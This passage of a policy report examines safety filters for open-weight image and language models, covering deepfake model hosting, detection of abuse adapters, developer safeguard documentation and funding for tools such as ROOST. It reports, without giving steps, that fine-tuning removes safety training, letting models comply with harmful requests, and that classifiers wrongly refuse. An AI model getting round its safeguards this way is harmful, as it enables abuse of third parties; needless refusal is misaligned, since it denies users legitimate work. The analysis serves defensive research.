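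The objection is stronger when applied to the decision to release a model. Tse and colleagues say developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get from it after fine-tuning, and should set a lower limit on dangerous abilities than they would for a closed model. They reject the idea that a filter released with a dangerous model makes it safe enough to publish.

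A developer assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon should assume that its safety filter has been removed. But when choosing which tools to release with the model, the developer should count the accidents and casual misuse that the filter is likely to prevent.

Stokel-Walker's reporting shows why the first decision is becoming more important. He cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. A filter released with such a model might discourage a bored student, but a criminal group would ignore it.

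### Closed models and their filters

Keeping the weights private prevents people from removing a filter, but the filter can still fail. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that researchers linked most of the attacks to Grok, xAI's closed model. Most of the victims in that sample were therefore not harmed by someone who had downloaded a model and deleted its filter. However, the sample may overstate Grok's share of all such attacks, because pictures made with a model run at home are harder to trace.

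Closed language models have similar failures. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) begins with the misuse of Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Fine-tuning can also weaken a closed model if the company lets customers do it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than 20 cents. That model is old, and the result doesn't show how well current services check what customers train.

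Gomes concludes that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may drive people to less visible providers. Most of his evidence comes from other restrictions, such as US export limits on AI chips, which were followed by smuggling. This evidence makes a similar shift plausible for open models, but doesn't show how large it would be.

Closed models still have two advantages. In the formula above, *k* is 1 for a closed service that filters every request, so a filter with 60% recall stops 600 of the 1,000 attempts. The company can also improve the filter for everyone at once, as xAI did when it restricted Grok's editing of real people. But the company has to choose to do so, and xAI acted only after a global backlash. A carefully run website built on an open model can be safer than a closed service whose owner filters very little.

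This comparison of filters leaves out people who would switch from closed models to open ones. If every closed service had a perfect filter, people who wanted harmful pictures would have more reason to run an open model at home. The benefit of better filters on closed services therefore depends partly on how easy it is to find an open model modified for abuse.

### What hosting platforms can remove

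Hosting platforms decide which of these models people can find easily. Tse and colleagues say that because the developer no longer controls access, checking customers and monitoring use now falls mainly to platforms and the companies that deploy models. Platforms can also act on a modified model before anyone has used it.

Civitai shows how much the wording of a rule can matter. In 2024 it banned suggestive pictures of real people from the site, but not the models that could produce them, so uploaders could comply by choosing decent sample pictures. Its approach to children was stricter. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site meant to produce realistic pictures of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material and was removing 5 to 10 a month. Both the site and the researchers could have missed disguised models, but the difference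 between finding none and finding more than 34,000 celebrity models is large.

In May 2025, three weeks after the Oxford study came out, Civitai announced that it would remove all models of identifiable people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, say that this covered all 35,000 models in the study. Users then moved roughly 5,000 models to Hugging Face, about one for every seven in the study. Many of the others may survive in private archives, but the ban removed them from the site where most people had been finding them.

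Hugging Face's written rules were already stricter. They prohibit sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues still found 197 deepfake models there in December 2024 and suggest that the platform mostly waits for complaints before acting. Lin and colleagues say it acts only when users report a model.

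The rules are less clear for language models. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into computer systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals may have been designed for something else. In early October 2026 the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for use in cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar descriptions remained available, and Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about the difference.

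Removing one file often has little effect because other people have already copied it. On average, people had repackaged each uncensored model in 10a Labs' study 2.4 times, and other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to five other platforms. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to the report, copies persist elsewhere.

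Platforms could also set rules for the three accounts that made more than half of the repackaged copies. This would affect many more files than searching for individual producers, most of whom had published a single model. Such accounts also convert ordinary models that people use for harmless purposes, so a platform would need to check the files rather than simply ban the accounts. Other people could take over the work, since the conversion is largely automatic.

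Platforms have more control over tools that run on their own servers. The nine image editors that AI Forensics tested were Hugging Face Spaces, which visitors use through a web page. Hugging Face could require a filter on every Space that edits photographs of people, and visitors could not delete it. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that after the study, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

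### Checking an adapter without generating a picture

A platform that wants to find harmful image models before anyone complains can't test every one. Civitai has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. In the United States and several other countries, it is also a crime to attempt to generate child sexual abuse material, even as a test.

Suriyakumar and colleagues, some of whom work at the child-protection organisation Thorn, developed a method that produces no pictures. In this method, called Gaussian probing, a program loads an adapter into the model, gives it the usual random noise to work from but no prompt, and records the numbers inside some of the model's layers at each step. It then averages these numbers:

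*Φ*(Δ) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (1/*T*) Σₜ *H*ₜ(Δ, *ν*ⱼ)

Here Δ is the adapter, *ν*ⱼ is one of *m* samples of noise, *T* is the number of steps, and *H*ₜ is the set of numbers recorded at step *t*. The result is a fixed-length list describing how the adapter changes the model's behaviour. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose purpose is known, uses this list to predict the purpose of a new adapter.

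Classifying an adapter's weights directly is easier to evade than Gaussian probing, because an uploader can alter the weights without changing what the adapter does. On adapters from Civitai, both methods initially had an AUROC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the classifier for raw weights relied partly on the fact that sexual adapters tended to contain larger numbers. When the researchers removed that clue without changing what the adapters did, its AUROC fell to 0.83, while that of Gaussian probing rose slightly to 0.94.

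The researchers then tested adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material, which they accessed through authorised organisations without handling any abuse images. Gaussian probing detected all of them. The samples were small, so the last column gives the lowest true recall consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence.

| Base model | Abuse adapters tested | Caught | Lowest plausible recall |
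|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | about 85% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | about 92% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 74 | 74 | about 96% |

The method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-sexual adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models, and 4.2% for FLUX.1 [dev]. It also flagged a few percent of the adult pornography adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these flags may be correct, because the makers could have trained those adapters partly on abuse images.

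Even a low false positive rate would create a lot of work on a large platform. Suppose people upload 100,000 adapters in a month and 50 of them are made for abuse. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1%, the platform would flag those 50 and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct. At a false positive rate of 4.2%, there would be about 4,200 false flags. Staff would have to review each flagged adapter without generating pictures, perhaps by looking at its description and the uploader's other files. This would still be far less work than examining all 100,000, and the platform could hold back the flagged files until someone had checked them.

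The method detects adapters trained directly on the prohibited material. It isn't designed to catch abilities that arise when users combine adapters or merge models, and it can't help with files that people exchange privately. The researchers also didn't test whether it can recognise models of particular adults, which made up most of the deepfake models on Civitai. These models were easy to find in 2024 because uploaders usually named them after the person, but a ban gives uploaders a reason to choose less obvious names.

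## Resources for safety tools compared with models

Some people who build free safety tools say that companies have long neglected such tools. In February 2025 a group of technology companies and charities launched ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that gives away online safety software. *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech*, by Jernite, called the shortage of safety tools a "long-neglected and critical gap", and *Launching ROOST*, by François, described "a market failure around safety technology". François runs ROOST and Jernite works for Hugging Face, one of its partners, so both were describing a problem they hoped their own project would solve. They may be right, but their claims need figures to support them.

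### What a fair comparison needs

Safety tools almost certainly get less money than models, but they are also much cheaper to make, so the difference doesn't show that they get too little. A classifier could cost 1% as much as the model it protects and still be good enough. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* explains how the company built its latest safety classifier from Llama 4 Scout, a language model it had already trained. Each of Scout's expert layers has one "shared expert", which processes every token, and sixteen others that each process only some. Meta deleted the sixteen and trained what was left to classify text and pictures, without repeating any of the expensive early training. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) describes an even lighter method, in which NVIDIA fine-tuned a small number of weights on top of a model that Meta had already released.

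A better test is whether a developer's next million dollars would do more good spent on safety tools than on the model. Nobody appears to have measured this. There are only indirect signs, such as how much money, staff and computing power the tools get, how long developers work on them before a release, and how well they document and maintain them.

### What developers document

The evidence is best for documentation. Casper and colleagues ranked organisations by total Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025, took the top ten that had released a general-purpose language model that year, and chose the most downloaded model or model family from each. They added six image and video models, mostly ones that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Then they read the technical reports and model cards, looking for five kinds of safeguard that users can't simply switch off.

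| Safeguard | Language model families that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Making copies of the model traceable | 0 | 0 |

Coverage of the six models in the first row ranges from a full section on IBM's Granite 3.3 to only one to three sentences on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Six may be too high a count, because some of the documents discuss safety training late in the process and not the filtering of the original data. The two image and video models are FLUX and Alibaba's Wan. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in which it fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it.

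Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. They also didn't judge the quality of the safeguards, so a paragraph about a poor data filter counts for more in their results than a sentence about a good one.

The survey also leaves out filters and classifiers that run alongside a model, so Stable Diffusion 1 gets no credit for its safety checker and several language model developers look less active than they are. Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released safety classifiers. Google has too, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard two weeks after the survey's cut-off date, so at least five of the ten organisations have published one.

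Those five and Microsoft are the six that mention safety in their choice of training data. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mention none of the five safeguards. Some developers publish several kinds of safety tools and others report none, so it is too broad to say that developers neglect them. Practices can also change quickly. Less than a year after the survey, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages.

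Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the zeros in the table. Developers may not use these methods, may use them without saying so, or may have no methods that work well enough. The third would reflect a lack of knowledge more than a lack of effort. The paper cites over 20 proposals for making models resist tampering, so researchers have worked on the problem, but outside testers have usually broken the defences they tried. A developer isn't neglecting safety by leaving out a defence that doesn't work, though it might still be spending too little on finding one that does.

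### Time, staff and computing power

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and gpt-oss-safeguard 12 weeks later. Meta released Llama Guard 4 in the same month as Llama 4, and the developers of Stable Diffusion added its filter three days before the public release. Nobody appears to have collected such dates for many models, so the typical delay is unknown.

A text classifier can check the output of any language model, so a delay in releasing new safety tools matters less for these models. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025, for example, could have used Llama Guard 4 with it the same day. A delay is a bigger problem when a new model can do something that older tools don't check, such as editing photographs.

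There is no public count of how many people at the large developers work on filters or classifiers, or how many work on the models. ROOST, which is more open about its staff, said in its project roadmap that by May 2026 it had received many contributions from volunteers and other organisations but hadn't yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team. It was advertising for engineers at the time, 15 months after announcing its funding, so the difficulty may have been recruitment rather than money.

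Companies sometimes contribute staff time to safety tools. The Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes an event to which companies sent senior engineers to test and improve shared child-safety tools, including gpt-oss-safeguard. Such events help find faults, but they last only days, and someone still has to fix the faults afterwards.

In some of its launches in 2025, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy before judging a piece of content. This computing power went to checking content in OpenAI's own services, where it controls the servers. People who download gpt-oss have to pay for any checking themselves. No developer seems to have published a similar figure for the safety tools it gives away.

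### Upkeep

IBM and NVIDIA published new versions of their safety classifiers in 2026, while Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI were apparently still on their 2025 versions. In August 2026, LM Studio's catalogue of models that people can run at home listed *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* as last updated on 29 October 2025, the day of its original release. The unchanged date is weak evidence of neglect, because developers rarely change weights after publishing them and usually release an improved classifier as a separate model.

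New versions of a safety tool don't always improve everything. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English text, 4 percentage points more than the previous version. In seven other languages it caught 43%, 2 points less than before, though it also wrongly flagged slightly less harmless text. Someone running a chatbot in Thai or Hindi wouldn't have gained much from the upgrade.

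Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* warns that "misaligned incentives and responsibilities" can make open tools hard to maintain. A company gets attention when it releases a classifier, but later repairs benefit everyone who uses it, so each user can wait for somebody else to make them. Some projects end up with nobody in charge. François (2025) says in *ROOST in Review* that ROOST spent part of its first year reviving "orphaned but critical projects".

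### Downloads

Download figures for safety tools vary widely, though one might expect low use if developers gave the tools too little attention. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, reports that Falconsai's classifier for explicit images was the second most downloaded model of any kind on Hugging Face in December 2025. The figures for Llama Guard 4 and for the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, come from their Hugging Face pages.

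| Model | Purpose | Downloads in a month | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai image classifier | Detects explicit pictures | 90.5 million | December 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General language model | over 3 million | March 2026 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Classifies text and pictures | 76,428 | May 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Classifies text under a written policy | 5,595 | August 2026 |

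People downloaded gpt-oss-120b more than 500 times as often as the classifier built from it, but they downloaded the explicit-image classifier about 30 times as often as gpt-oss-120b. Download comparisons can therefore make safety tools look either neglected or thriving, depending on which tool is compared.

Neither ratio is a good measure of protection. A company can download a classifier once and check a billion messages with it, while an automated system that fetches the files each time it restarts may add thousands of downloads. The figures also come from different dates. Chang and colleagues put gpt-oss-safeguard at over 40,000 downloads a month soon after its release. Download counts also don't show how many people maintain a tool. A heavily used classifier with one or two maintainers would be a very good candidate for more funding.

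### ROOST's money and what it pays for

ROOST started with $28 million, according to François, or more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). Its founding partners include Google, OpenAI, Roblox, Discord and charities such as the Knight Foundation. If a leading model costs $300 million to train, ROOST's initial funding would cover about 9% of that cost.

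Even that comparison flatters tools for open models, because most of ROOST's work is for websites where people talk to each other. It has two main products:

- Osprey looks for suspicious patterns of behaviour, such as many new accounts posting the same link. Discord built it and donated it, and the social network Bluesky uses it.
- Coop is a program in which human moderators review reported content. ROOST bought the technology from a company called Cove and added tools for reporting child sexual abuse material to the US authorities' clearing house.

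A company with an image generator could use Coop to review flagged pictures, but it would still need a filter to flag them. ROOST helps people use detection models that others have made, rather than building new ones. It says some of its planned features depend on getting enough money and staff.

Matching the protections of an established social network is expensive for small companies. When ROOST launched, Bluesky said it takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars". At the end of 2025, François wrote that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. There has been progress since then. News published alongside ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* covers Coop 1.0 and a study, announced in November 2026, of how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material.

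Another funder, Safe Online, invested nearly $15 million in child online safety in general in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. No budget for a shared effort appears to list spending on tools for open-weight models separately, so the amount could be anything from a few million dollars a year to almost nothing.

### Reasons to expect too little spending

Without good figures, the case for "under-resourced" rests largely on incentives. It has several parts, and some are stronger than others.

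Most of the harm from a missing filter falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. A student whose classmate makes a fake nude of her isn't a customer, so she can't take her business elsewhere. Tse and colleagues add that responsibility is still unsettled when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. If a better filter would cost a developer $1 million, prevent $5 million in harm to outsiders, and bring in $400,000 of extra business, the developer would lose $600,000 by building it, even though society would gain.

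The law can change this calculation. If the filter also removed a 10% chance of a $10 million fine, it would save the developer $1 million on average, which would make it worth building. The new European rules give companies that run image generators a similar incentive, but the incentive is much weaker for a developer that publishes only weights.

Filters also cause problems for the people who use them. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 11% of harmless English answers. Everyday answers are probably easier to judge than Meta's test material, but even a 1% rate would interrupt someone who asks 50 questions a day about once every two days. Meta also found in some tests that checking users' messages prevented more unsafe answers than checking the model's replies, but made the system refuse more often. Wrong refusals can do serious damage in security work. According to TechRadar's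 *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools prevented a full investigation of a recent incident at Hugging Face. This is a good example if the cause was that the tools' safeguards misclassified the investigators as attackers.

Speed is becoming a weaker excuse for going without a safety classifier. A classifier that writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict has to run about 300 times in a row. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a classifier with 3 billion weights that gives its verdict in a single token and runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral reports that it matches or beats open classifiers up to seven times its size. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, says that companies often decide based on cost whether to check every request or only a sample, so a cheap classifier could protect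 many more people. The developer of an open model doesn't pay to run the filter, so the running cost better explains why a website owner might leave a filter out than why a developer wouldn't build one.

Competition is a more general worry, because a rival can skip safeguards and release sooner. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The worry is strong for safeguards in the weights, which can make a model worse. One defence against tampering reduced a Llama model's score on general questions by more than half, and few developers would accept that while their rivals didn't have to. The worry is much weaker for add-on tools, because users who dislike a removable filter can remove it, so a developer loses few users by including one. The bigger problem with add-on tools may be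 that any company can build on one, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, without paying for its development. This is good for safety but gives each company a reason to wait for others to develop such tools.

A removable tool may also earn its developer little credit. The survey by Casper and colleagues doesn't count such tools, and Tse and colleagues want developers to ignore them when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that a developer could greatly improve its filter without looking any better on these measures. Developers can evidently earn credit for releasing a classifier, though. Tse and colleagues list publishing a safety classifier with the weights as an example of best practice, and OpenAI got plenty of favourable attention for gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's *A New Milestone for Open Source Safety Infrastructure and Transparency* describes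 its presentation at the Paris Peace Forum, on a panel with the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Later corrections to a classifier would probably attract less attention.

Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to research safeguards built into a model's weights. They describe the work as potentially "high-risk" and of limited reward, because every safeguard will fail against someone who tries hard enough. But partial protection can still be valuable, and they argue that combining several imperfect methods could reduce risk substantially. They also point to an obstacle that would take few resources to remove. Some major developers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith safety testers alone, and some hinder them with legal terms or technical barriers.

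### Why companies build safety tools anyway

At least half a dozen large companies have released classifiers, despite these arguments for expecting very few free safety tools. Some want business customers. NVIDIA describes its Nemotron classifier as "ready for commercial use", and a bank that wants a chatbot on its website will probably ask about safety before it buys anything. A free tool can also advertise a paid one. Zentropi publishes the weights of its text classifier, CoPE-B, but only subscribers get the version that also handles pictures. In announcing Shieldstral, Mistral said it built the tool with Forge, the platform it offers for training custom models.

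Companies also have reputational and political reasons to build safety tools. Those that want governments to leave open models alone have a reason to show that they take the risks seriously. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which asks for regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says that members will build and share open tools, with an emphasis on finding and fixing security flaws in software. Mistral, one of the first members, released its Shieldstral classifier eight days after the launch, but it must have started work well before then, so the alliance can't be the main reason the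 classifier exists.

Companies may release safety tools mainly because they already need them themselves. Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its training data and moderate its product Vibe. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard from the system that checks content in its own services, and Discord wrote Osprey for its own moderators. Once a company has paid for a tool, giving it away costs relatively little, and other people may find its faults for free.

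Reuse also helps explain why some tools are missing. A company that keeps a model on its own servers has to classify text and pictures, so it has a classifier to share. It has much less need for a model that resists tampering, since outsiders can't change the weights on its servers. It also doesn't need a watermark in the weights, because it can add one as the model generates output. Companies don't build these two safeguards for their own products, so they have none to share, and both are largely absent from the documents that Casper and colleagues read. ROOST is unlikely to fill this gap, because both of its main products began as tools that companies had already built, either for their own use or to sell. Safeguards that matter only after the weights are public will probably need money from funders who don't expect to use them, such as governments and charities, or a law that makes developers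 pay for them.
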